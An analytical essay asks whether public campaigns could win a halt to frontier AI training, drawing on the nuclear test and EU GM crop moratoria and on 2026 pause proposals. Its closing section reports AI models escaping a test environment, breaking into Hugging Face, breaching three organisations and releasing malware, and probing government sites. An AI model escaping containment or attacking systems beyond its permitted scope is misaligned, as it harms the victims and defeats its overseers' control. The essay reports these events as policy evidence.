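# Could a public campaign win a halt to frontier AI training? Five conditions from the nuclear test and GM crop moratoria

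## Two past moratoria and the halt sought for AI training

A moratorium suspends an activity but leaves open whether it will resume. A government can declare one, or one can arise de facto when officials stop making the decisions the activity depends on. Diplomats and scientists have tried moratoria on commercial whaling, mining in Antarctica and human cloning, among other activities. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) reviews twelve moratoria, two of which came after large public campaigns. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, and the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops from 1999 to 2004.

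Since 2023, scientists, campaign groups and some politicians have called for a pause, moratorium or ban on training the most capable new AI models. The nuclear test and GM crop moratoria help in judging whether a public campaign could win such a halt. Whether a halt would be good is a separate question, and an estimate of its chances is useful to both supporters and opponents.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

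The United States exploded the first nuclear weapon in New Mexico in July 1945. The Soviet Union followed in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and through the 1950s all three tested bigger and bigger bombs, mostly in the open air. An explosion in the atmosphere throws radioactive material, called fallout, high up, where winds carry it across borders before it comes down as dust or in rain. The heavier particles land near the test site within hours, while the finest can circle the globe and take years to settle.

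All three governments hurried through a last series of tests in the late summer and autumn of 1958. On 31 October their negotiators opened talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November, and then none of the three tested again for nearly three years. The suspension rested on each government's separate announcement, not on a treaty.

The nuclear test moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union exploded a bomb in the atmosphere. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks later and in the atmosphere the following spring. On 5 August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty in Moscow that forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It took effect that October. Underground tests remained lawful, and all three countries continued them.

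### New GM crops in the European Union, 1999 to 2004

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by inserting one from an unrelated species. In the 1990s the most common kinds either tolerated a weedkiller or produced a protein that is poisonous to certain insects.

No company could sell a GM crop in the EU without approval. Under a 1990 directive (an EU law that member states write into their own law), the company applied to the authorities of one member state, who assessed the risks to health and the environment. If they were satisfied and no other state objected, their approval applied across the EU. If another state objected, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted a decision and the member states voted on it.

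The EU's last GM approvals before the moratorium came in October 1998. In June 1999, several governments declared at a meeting of EU environment ministers that they would hold up new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. The EU never passed a law ordering a halt, but it approved no applications, which made this a de facto moratorium. It lasted until May 2004, when the Commission cleared an insect-resistant sweetcorn for sale as food. Farmers in Spain grew GM maize throughout under an earlier approval.

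### The terms of the AI debate

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, and training is the computation that sets them. A computer runs the model on some data, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, uses a very large body of data. Developers then train the model further, for instance on examples of good answers or on tasks that software can score. Frontier AI training means all of these stages when they produce one of the most capable new models.

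Inference means running a finished model to answer users or do tasks. Typing a question into ChatGPT sets off inference, not training. Both use compute, the calculation done by specialised chips in data centres. Krueger (2026) writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that today's AI chips can train or run any model. This point is central to the plan for a halt proposed by David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded a non-profit to warn the public about AI.

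A halt to training would therefore leave existing models in use, much as the EU's stop on new approvals left the older GM maize in Spanish fields. Some current demands go further.

### Four forms of halt

Herzog and Parson counted eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the global climate, and found most of them vague about what a moratorium would achieve or how. The demands about AI vary just as much, and people who say "pause" may mean any of at least four different things.

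The most detailed proposal is a US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled it on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that outdoes people at most mental work, and temporarily pause "advanced" AI development. The pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written safety rules, as Scripps News reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). After that, a company building advanced AI would need a federal charter, and regulators would have to approve each advanced model before its release. Breaking the ban could bring up to 20 years in prison.

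People could keep using today's AI products. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar told reporters. The scope of the ban and the pause is less clear. In their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can disempower humanity. Three weeks later, the first half of the definition had become AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to Common Dreams in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A model that only equalled human performance would meet the earlier wording but not the later one. The bill would also ban what its sponsors call precursor characteristics, which Roll Call listed in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) as an AI's capacity to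 help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify its own functions. Which training runs the pause would stop depends on the word "advanced", which the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders did not quantify in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but reporters thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

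A second group of campaigners wants an international agreement. Their best-known text is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field. They asked for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. They named no treaty or government, but others have. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt (2026), a Labour member of the House of Lords, took the statement as grounds for Britain to lead negotiations and cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that states can agree on such things. Because superintelligence does not yet exist, governments enforcing a prohibition would have to decide which training runs might produce it and stop those.

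The signatories of a joint statement dated 29 September 2026 want an immediate worldwide stop to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI, which they define as "advanced or autonomous" models that could do severe or widespread harm. They ask governments to impose the moratorium and begin negotiating a binding treaty, companies to stop at once, and investors to pause their financing. The count of more than 60 signatories includes individuals as well as organisations, as the title of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* indicates. The full text appears in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), published by Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group that signed it. Deployment and sale mostly involve inference, so the demand, read literally, would take some existing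 products off the market, which neither Sanders nor Casar proposes.

The signatories set five conditions for lifting the moratorium:

- independent certification of models before release
- company disclosure of safety spending, incidents and failed tests
- human rights and environmental checks backed by civil and criminal liability
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control
- strict limits on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

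That is a long list, and several items would need new law in many countries.

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries called for international oversight of frontier AI, with common standards and ways to verify them. They stopped short of explicitly asking for a slowdown, as The Straits Times noted in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Neither the United States nor China took part.

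The companies could also slow down together. This was the main request of the March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed, including Elon Musk. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. This remains the most exact demand about training that anyone has made to the companies. The signatories also wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly.

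Company heads have since moved some way towards the idea of a pause, always with a condition attached. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said something similar in February, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to "pace the frontier", and his competitors Musk and Sam Altman publicly backed him, according to *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* in The Straits Times. He asked for a coordinated slowdown, which is weaker than the 2023 pause because a company can train more slowly and still train the most capable model in the world.

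Finally, campaigners and legislators have targeted the data centres and hardware used for AI. Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March 2026, having announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. The definition covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The moratorium would end only when Congress passes laws that expressly lift it and that, among other things, require federal approval of AI products, protect workers and household electricity bills, and give local communities a veto. The bill would also bar exports of computing hardware for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without comparable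 laws.

The bill would not stop training runs in existing data centres. It would cap the growth of compute, which would limit frontier AI training gradually, as developers ran short of capacity. Krueger thinks this is not enough and wants to restrict the chips themselves. He says that he and 26 other researchers have proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models. The campaign group PauseAI also treats hardware as the easiest point of control. However, its paper *The Feasibility of a Pause* describes compute as a way to enforce a law or treaty, not a substitute for one.

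### What would count as a win, and five conditions for it

A campaign won a halt if, without organised public pressure, the halt would probably not have come, or would have come later or been weaker. It is not enough that the campaign came first. Whether the two older moratoria meet this definition depends on the historical evidence. If the heads of AI companies slowed training only because their own engineers had frightened them, the slowdown would not meet it.

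Five conditions are relevant to whether a campaign could win a halt to frontier AI training. Each can be assessed with the same test for nuclear bombs, GM crops and AI models.

1. Visible harm: can ordinary people see damage, or a plain danger of it, and trace it to the technology without having to take an expert's forecast on trust?
2. An actor able to block: does some office-holder or public body have the legal power to stop the activity, or to withhold a permission it needs, and also the will to use that power?
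3. Buyers who can refuse: can the people and firms that pay for the product turn it down at little cost to themselves, in numbers large enough to hurt the sellers?
4. A low cost of stopping: would the governments and companies that have to accept the halt lose little money, security or standing by it?
5. Rivals who also stop: would the other countries and companies able to do the same work halt too, and could each of them check on the rest?

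The four forms of halt depend on these conditions to different degrees. Congress could freeze data-centre construction in the United States without China's consent, but Hassabis supports a pause only if his rivals stop too.

Each condition gets one of three grades for AI as of December 2026, with supporting evidence. "Present" means the facts pass the test. "Partly present" means they pass it for only some of the people or countries concerned, or for one form of halt and not another. "Missing" means they fail it as of that date, though they might pass it a year later.

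## Testing whether campaigns won the two moratoria

Public campaigns against nuclear tests and GM crops began before governments stopped the tests and the crop approvals, but that timing is weak evidence that the campaigns caused either halt. Governments have their own reasons for stopping things, and any campaign running at the time will look like the cause. Whether a campaign won a halt depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

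The claim can still be tested in four ways. The first is to date the pressure and the decision, since pressure that came after the decision cannot have caused it. The second is to look for what the decision-makers told each other, preferably in private. The third is to list the other things that could have produced the same decision and ask whether they would have been enough on their own. The fourth is to find places where a similar campaign failed.

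### What Eisenhower and Dulles told each other in 1958

The American decision to stop nuclear tests is the easiest to examine, because the State Department has published many of the secret minutes in its series *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

By early 1958 the campaign was international. Activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in the United States in 1957. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by thousands of scientists, and in February the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament began in Britain. According to Time's *Who called the Geneva test-ban conference?*, President Eisenhower insisted from 1955 to 1957 that he would negotiate a test ban only as part of a wider disarmament package. He was still dismissive on 8 April 1958, when he wrote in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (Eisenhower, 1958) that it was "peculiar"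 for the Soviet Union to announce a halt just after a very intense series of tests. On 22 August he announced that the United States would suspend its own tests.

The pressure therefore came first, and the policy reversed in four and a half months. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, did the most to push for the change. On 24 March he proposed a two-year halt to testing, arguing that a Soviet announcement was probably days away and that good world opinion "was vital to our cause in the long run". Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested the bombs, opposed him, along with Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Twining feared that allies would think the Americans were frightened. The group let the proposal drop, according to Dulles's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*.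 A day later Strauss told the White House that Dulles now agreed with him, according to *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster*.

After Moscow announced its halt on 31 March, Dulles tried again. On 26 April he warned disarmament advisers that the United States could lose its British, German and Japanese allies within a few years unless it soon made some visible move towards disarmament (minutes enclosed in *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower*, Dulles, 1958). Four days later he told Eisenhower in a memorandum that the political losses from more testing seemed to outweigh the "slight military gains", and recommended a conditional suspension (U.S. State Department, 1958).

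On 10 July, Eisenhower and Dulles discussed the growing foreign pressure. Eisenhower said he was inclined to tell the Atomic Energy Commission to add any tests it really needed to the series already under way, because he would probably have to take "a political decision soon" (Greene, 1958, *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*).

By early August Dulles was blunter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He told Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission that without a radical step the country would in effect choose to "go it alone" as a militaristic nation. He said Japan's government could not stand with the United States, and that India's government and those likely to come to power in Britain and Germany would not. He thought isolation was a greater danger than a massive atomic attack, as long as the United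 States kept its power to retaliate.

Dulles said all this in secret, so he was not playing to the public. But he was trying to win an argument with two other departments, and ministers in that position exaggerate. People who rejected the campaigners' case are better witnesses. *Memorandum to the President* (1958), which favoured continued testing, complained in February that many people saw a stop as "forced from a reluctant United States by the pressure of righteous world opinion". In May the Atomic Energy Commission's own advisory committee warned of an approaching crisis over testing because of widespread unease about fallout. Its members thought much of that unease was unfounded (according to a footnote to a memorandum by Dulles), but they still recommended that the president offer to restrict tests.

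### Would the tests have stopped anyway?

The most serious rival explanation is that the Americans stopped testing because their scientific advisers judged that they were ahead. In April the President's Science Advisory Committee concluded that a suspension with inspection, once that summer's tests were over, would suit the United States militarily. James Killian, its chairman, said the country would have a lead in warheads over a wide range of sizes and types, and he doubted the need for five more years of testing for marginal improvements. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had found in March that heavy American warheads were close to the best achievable performance, although lightweight ones for missiles such as Polaris might need many more tests, according to the U.S. State Department.

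Strauss and Quarles agreed that the United States was ahead but wanted to keep testing. In August Quarles repeated that the country would lose militarily by stopping. The lead meant the United States could accept a stop, but the officials responsible for the weapons still did not want one.

The effect of Soviet propaganda is harder to separate from that of the campaign. In August the U.S. State Department objected to limiting only the size of tests because Moscow could go on exploiting the issue around the world. *Memorandum From Cumming (INR) to John Foster Dulles* reports American intelligence's judgment that the Soviets were making political use of an ordinary gap between their test series. But a Soviet announcement about nuclear tests could embarrass Washington only if people in Tokyo and London already cared about them. Moscow had also been calling for a ban since at least 1955 and had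 helped to make them care.

Some of Dulles's advisers had a different motive. Robert Lovett and John McCloy, both former senior officials, favoured an early announcement largely because it would weaken the demand for a summit with Khrushchev.

Dulles appealed to world opinion in March and lost, then made much the same appeal in August and won. In between, Moscow announced its halt, Killian's committee made a military case for stopping, and scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect tests. Congress also changed the law so that Britain could receive American weapons information, which made the British readier to give up their own tests. Public pressure plainly wasn't enough by itself, but it is hard to see why Dulles would have raised the matter in March, or returned to it after losing, if there had been none.

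Public pressure probably hastened the 1958 suspension. This falls slightly short of showing that campaigns won it, because the opinion that worried Dulles also came from fallout itself, newspapers and Soviet broadcasts. That opinion was mostly foreign, and campaigners in Britain and Japan may have influenced Washington indirectly, by frightening their own governments.

Historians differ over how much each influence mattered. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives the disarmament movement a leading role. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) examines how scientists who met across the Iron Curtain influenced Moscow, a question American minutes cannot settle. Benjamin Greene, in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate* (2007), argues that Eisenhower had long been interested in a ban and that Killian's committee finally gave him technical support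 against Strauss. Toshihiro Higuchi's *Political Fallout* (2020) traces the dispute over how dangerous fallout was and treats public alarm and scientific advice as parts of it. The 1958 minutes fit Greene's account of the science advisers quite well, but the advisers' report does not explain why Dulles had proposed a stop a month earlier.

### The EU's stop on new GM crops

Activists had questioned the safety of GM crops since the 1980s, when most Europeans had barely heard of them. Opinion shifted quickly after 1996. Several countries banned crops in 1997 that the EU had already approved, supermarkets began dropping GM ingredients in March 1998, and the environment ministers made their declaration in June 1999. This order fits the campaign explanation, and it also shows that the supermarkets reinforced a political shift that had already begun.

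The ministers' motives are harder to establish than Dulles's because several governments acted together, each with its own voters and parties, and no single set of minutes could show why they all acted. They said approvals should wait for stricter rules, but a government would say that whether it feared Greenpeace, distrusted the Commission or simply wanted better rules.

The main rival explanation for the GM moratorium is BSE, or mad cow disease. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle, after years of saying that beef was safe. Europeans stopped trusting official assurances about food, and the first GM imports arrived the same year. BSE cannot fully explain the moratorium, because the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification and somebody had to connect the two in the public mind. But campaigners had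 received little attention before 1996. Probably neither BSE nor the campaign alone would have stopped the approvals.

Farm protectionism is a weaker explanation for the GM moratorium than it first appears. European farmers stood to gain by keeping American maize and soya out, but those who joined the campaign also had non-economic motives, and environmentalists and protected industries struck no grand bargain. The biotechnology companies opposed the campaign and lost.

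The European Commission was also weak when the ministers met, because all its members had resigned in March 1999 after a report on fraud and mismanagement and were serving only as caretakers. This helps explain why the Commission did not force approvals through, but not why governments objected to them.

The scholarship on GM crops is less divided than the nuclear literature. *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), by Rachel Schurman and William Munro, stresses the activists' ideas and networks and European food companies' exposure to activist pressure. Thomas Bernauer's *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003) combines public opinion and pressure groups with the EU's structure, in which the strictest governments could draw the others toward stricter rules. *When Cooperation Fails* (2009), by Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer, gives more weight to institutions and to BSE. Yves Tiberghien has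 studied how EU bodies competed to look legitimate to a distrustful public. All of them treat public pressure as one cause among several.

### Harrison's estimates

Charlie Harrison quantified the effect of protest in two 2023 studies, done during a summer research project for the Existential Risk Alliance. The larger study, on GM crops, took 70 to 80 hours of reading and included a survey of six expert historians. The research on the other technologies, in Harrison (2023), *Efficacy of AI Activism*, took two to four hours per case. Harrison disclosed having taken part in AI protests.

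Each estimate is the probability of the outcome with the protests minus its probability without them, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
| Tighter British emissions policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard climate-engineering experiment | 30–60 |
| EU stop on new GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar climate-engineering experiment | 10–30 |
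| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties that followed the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden dropping its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter world rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison calls the ranges confidence intervals, but they are one person's judgement, not a calculation from a sample. The list leaves out the 1958 moratorium. Its cases are also ones in which protest looked influential from the start, so they cannot show how often protest works. Even with these limits, the estimates follow a pattern. The two entries for international agreements are near the bottom, and the highest figures are for decisions that a university, a single government or the EU could take alone.

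The GM figure must be converted before it can be used to judge whether the campaign won the halt. Suppose the stop had a 60% chance with the campaign and a 20% chance without it, an effect of 40 points. Given that the stop happened, the probability that it needed the campaign is about 67% (40 divided by 60). If the chances were instead 95% and 55%, the effect would still be 40 points, but the probability would be about 42% (40 divided by 95). Both calculations assume that protest never made a stop less likely.

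If a campaign raised the chance of a halt by 40 percentage points, the halt "probably would not have come" without it as long as the chance with the campaign was below 80%. For a 30-point effect the ceiling is 60%, and a 50-point effect always passes. An 80% chance of a Europe-wide stop seems high, even for someone who knew in 1996 that a big campaign was coming. On Harrison's numbers, it is more likely than not that the campaign won the EU stop, but the probability is not far above 50%.

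### Where the same kind of campaign failed

Environmental groups also campaigned against GM crops in the United States, where biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Approvals continued, and by 2018 American farmers were growing GM crops on more than 70 million hectares. Harrison puts Europe's share of the world's GM crop area at 0.05%.

Campaigning alone therefore doesn't produce a halt. The comparison is less useful for showing what does, because the United States differed in several ways at once. It had found no BSE in its cattle at the time, federal agencies approved the crops, and no state could hold up an approval for the whole country.

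The 1963 treaty gives a closer comparison, because the governments, the weapons and many of the campaigners were the same before and after it, but tests moved underground and fallout largely disappeared. The movement shrank, and the tests went on for decades. Dulles had already suggested in an April 1958 memorandum that the United States might promise to resume testing only underground or at very high altitude, where it would not "pollute the atmosphere". Governments gave up the tests that frightened people and kept the others, as one would expect if public fear mattered. But they also had another reason to keep underground tests, because small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, which made a ban on them difficult to enforce.

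A campaign did eventually stop underground tests at one site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In 1989, after tests there released radioactive gas, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded the Nevada–Semipalatinsk movement. The authorities cancelled 11 of the 18 tests scheduled that year, and the site closed in 1991. President Nazarbayev acknowledged that the protests were key to the closure. Harrison's much lower estimate for Kazakhstan, 5 to 15 points, is for its surrender of the weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, a decision in which American diplomacy and money mattered more.

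Semipalatinsk is a partial exception to the lesson of 1963. People living near the underground test site could still see a danger, and the Soviet state they were pressing was losing control. Campaigners elsewhere had neither advantage for most of the Cold War.

### Does every powerful technology spread in the end?

The campaigns might matter little if technologies like AI cannot be held back for long. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, argues this in *The Coming Wave* (2023) about general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy and lead to other inventions, as printing and electricity did. His examples include the Ottomans, who did without printing presses until 1727; Japan's shoguns, who kept foreigners out for nearly three centuries; and the Chinese emperors, who turned away British manufactures. In the long run, he writes,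 "none of it worked". He thinks modern treaties have done little better, since states break the chemical weapons ban, and he counts only nuclear weapons as a partial exception.

Harrison first answers that a technology can be stopped for a while even if it eventually spreads, and that even a short pause might matter greatly for AI. This is a good reply for judging a moratorium, because a suspension can succeed without being permanent, and 300 years is a long time. Both sides of the argument use the Japanese example. Matthijs Maas, writing in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), lists the shogunate's 250-year ban on firearms as a case of restraint.

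Harrison's other objection is that electricity and printing are the wrong comparison. Individual inventors developed them, whereas a handful of very large companies are building frontier AI, amid rivalry between the United States and China. The comparison should depend on who is driving a technology and why people want to stop it, and on both counts nuclear weapons or GM crops may be closer to AI. This rules out Suleyman's examples, but it doesn't show that AI is easier to stop. A few companies are easier to find and regulate than thousands of tinkerers, but state rivalry makes a halt harder.

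Maas thinks people underestimate past restraint because weapons that were never built are much less well known than those that were. His examples include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The reasons were mostly cost, bureaucratic infighting, doubts about feasibility or diplomatic bargaining. Public pressure, treaty commitments or worry about risk seemed decisive in only a few cases. He also notes that AI lacks some features that helped elsewhere, such as a long development period with no profitable products.

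AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds civilian examples of restraint, including American nuclear power, which regulation made uneconomic for decades, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The paper also acknowledges that most technologies face no ban. Together these lists show that restraint sometimes works. They don't show how often campaigns succeed, because nobody has compiled a matching list of campaigns that failed.

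### What two cases can prove

Five conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and two moratoria can show at most two of those combinations. Any pattern in the two cases might be a coincidence, particularly as both are famous because the halt happened.

Two cases can still show that a halt is possible without a particular condition. The public did not buy nuclear tests, so a halt does not always need buyers who can refuse. The EU stopped approving GM crops while American farmers planted more of them, so a halt does not always need rivals to stop too. The other three conditions are visible harm, an actor able to block and little to lose by stopping. These can be present or absent in eight combinations. Even if both moratoria had all three, we would have seen only one combination and could not tell whether each condition was necessary, merely helpful or irrelevant.

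The list of five conditions may also be incomplete. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology whose work appears in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, found that complete bans on a weapon tend to hold better than complicated rules about its use. For example, "no gas" is easier to agree on than "some gas". Adding a simple rule as a sixth condition would double the number of combinations to 64.

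We therefore have to combine the history with reasoning about how a halt works. An actor able to block is necessary almost by definition, because somebody has to stop the activity or refuse permission, even if that somebody is the company itself. The other four conditions can partly make up for one another. Dulles accepted the military disadvantage of a halt because he thought continuing to test would do more political damage. If public fear had been weaker, the same military disadvantage might have decided the matter against a halt. If AI lacks an actor able to block, a halt is out of reach until one appears, whereas lacking one of the other conditions lowers the chances by an amount we can't estimate from two cases.

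## Condition one: harm the public can see

The campaigns against nuclear tests and GM crops each drew on a danger in something people had at home, milk in the first case and food in the second. Whether AI offers campaigners a comparable danger depends on three criteria.

1. People can attribute the harm to the technology. They may need a laboratory to measure it, but they can name the cause.
2. The harm, or exposure to it, reaches ordinary lives, beyond the soldiers, specialists or companies directly involved.
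3. The harm continues while the activity continues, so that stopping would bring relief.

A single accident can pass the first two tests and still lead to nothing more than an inquiry and a repair.

Two overlapping kinds of event can make people notice a harm. A trigger event is a publicised event that quickly makes many people care about an issue, whether or not it hurt anyone. A warning shot is an event in which the technology causes serious harm or plainly shows that it could.

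### Fallout in fish and milk

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with the force of 15 million tonnes of TNT, although its designers had expected about 6 million. Radioactive ash fell on more than 200 islanders, many of whom suffered burns and lost hair. It also fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was fishing outside the area the Americans had closed to shipping. All 23 crewmen developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

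Strauss, speaking for the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the boat must have been inside the closed area. Few people in Japan believed him. Inspectors were finding radioactive tuna in the markets, and the authorities destroyed hundreds of tonnes of it. Women in one Tokyo district did much to start a petition against hydrogen bombs, which collected more than 30 million signatures by the summer of 1955. The Bravo test both warned the public of the danger and set off mass opposition. Anyone with a Geiger counter could detect the radiation in the fish and connect it to the bomb.

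Far from the test sites, the evidence was strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body treats much like calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk store some of it in their bones, where it gives off radiation for decades. Parents could not see or taste it, but laboratories could measure it, and each new series of tests added more.

The size of the danger was much less certain. The Atomic Energy Commission compared the doses with natural radiation and called the risk to each person tiny. Its critics multiplied that risk by the world's population and estimated thousands of deaths, and both claims could be true. Nobody could name a child whom fallout had killed, so even in the nuclear case the public was responding mostly to measured exposure and a disputed estimate of harm.

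The most famous evidence, the Baby Tooth Survey, came too late to influence Eisenhower and Dulles in the 1958 decision to suspend testing. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis started the survey that December, after the suspension had begun, and asked parents to send in their children's milk teeth. Their first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. By then the Soviet Union and the United States were already testing again. The survey may have helped the 1963 treaty.

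In polls, American support for a test halt depended heavily on whether the question assumed other countries would stop too. In 1957, about 63% told Gallup that the United States should stop testing if all other nations, including Russia, agreed to stop. In April 1958, just after Moscow's announcement, Gallup asked about the United States stopping its own tests without that guarantee, and only about three in ten agreed. The suspension Eisenhower offered in August depended on Soviet restraint, so it was closer to what people had backed in 1957. Even so, Dulles worried mostly about foreign opinion. A visible harm can apparently put pressure on a government through people abroad whose goodwill it needs.

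### GM food that had injured nobody

No one has shown that eating an approved GM crop injured anybody. The World Health Organization considers the GM foods on the international market unlikely to harm health. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 130 EU-funded research projects and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The US National Academies of Sciences reached a similar conclusion about food safety in 2016, but found that weeds resistant to weedkiller had become a serious farming problem. These reviews came after the moratorium, but nobody knew of an injury in 1999 either.

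Opposition still rose steeply in the EU's Eurobarometer surveys between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The events that did most to frighten people had little or nothing to do with GM crops.

After the BSE crisis of March 1996, official assurances that there was "no evidence of harm" sounded much like what ministers had said about beef. In February 1997 scientists near Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. Cloning copies genes rather than altering them, so the news had no bearing on whether GM soya was safe to eat, but it made the idea of scientists interfering with nature vivid.

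The third event did involve GM food. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that rats fed on GM potatoes had grown poorly and had weakened immune systems. The potatoes were an experimental line that no company was selling. His institute suspended him, and a review by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, found in 1999 that his experiments were too flawed to support the claim. By then his suspension had become a story of its own. He seemed to have lost his job for warning the public, which was easier to follow than a dispute about rat diets.

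All three were trigger events, not warning shots. They affected people who were often already uneasy. Half of Greeks, for example, opposed GM food in 1996. The tone of newspaper coverage probably mattered more than the amount, as reporters dwelt on the risks and wrote little about the benefits.

Perceived harm was therefore enough. GM food passed the second and third tests easily, because everyone eats and each new approval would put more of it on the shelves. It passed the first because people could name what they feared, even though the fear lacked evidence. In both precedents, others had put something into people's food or air without asking them. That involuntary exposure seems to have mattered more than the number of people injured.

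### The AI incidents of 2026

AI has now had warning shots of its own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code (ARY News, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare*, 2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had taken part.

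Anthropic made a similar disclosure at the end of July. Its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models released malicious software that ran on 15 systems. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

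These incidents are easier to attribute than fallout was. Strauss disputed where the Lucky Dragon had been, but the AI companies published the facts themselves, so the public could learn that a model had attacked a real company without relying on a forecast.

The incidents do badly on the other two tests. The victims were organisations, and most people would have known nothing about the break-ins without the news. Each episode ended when staff stopped the agents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and that he was a little surprised more people weren't reacting the same way. He felt it more strongly because his company's models were responsible, while most of the public had only read about a website they had never visited.

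The outages of November 2026 may be different, because bank customers and air travellers would be affected directly and wouldn't need a researcher to tell them that a payment or a flight had failed. On 18 November, Fortune ran a headline about four major US systems breaking in six days. A headline the day before described the White House as "starting to admit" that bank accounts and airline tickets were under attack from "rogue AI".

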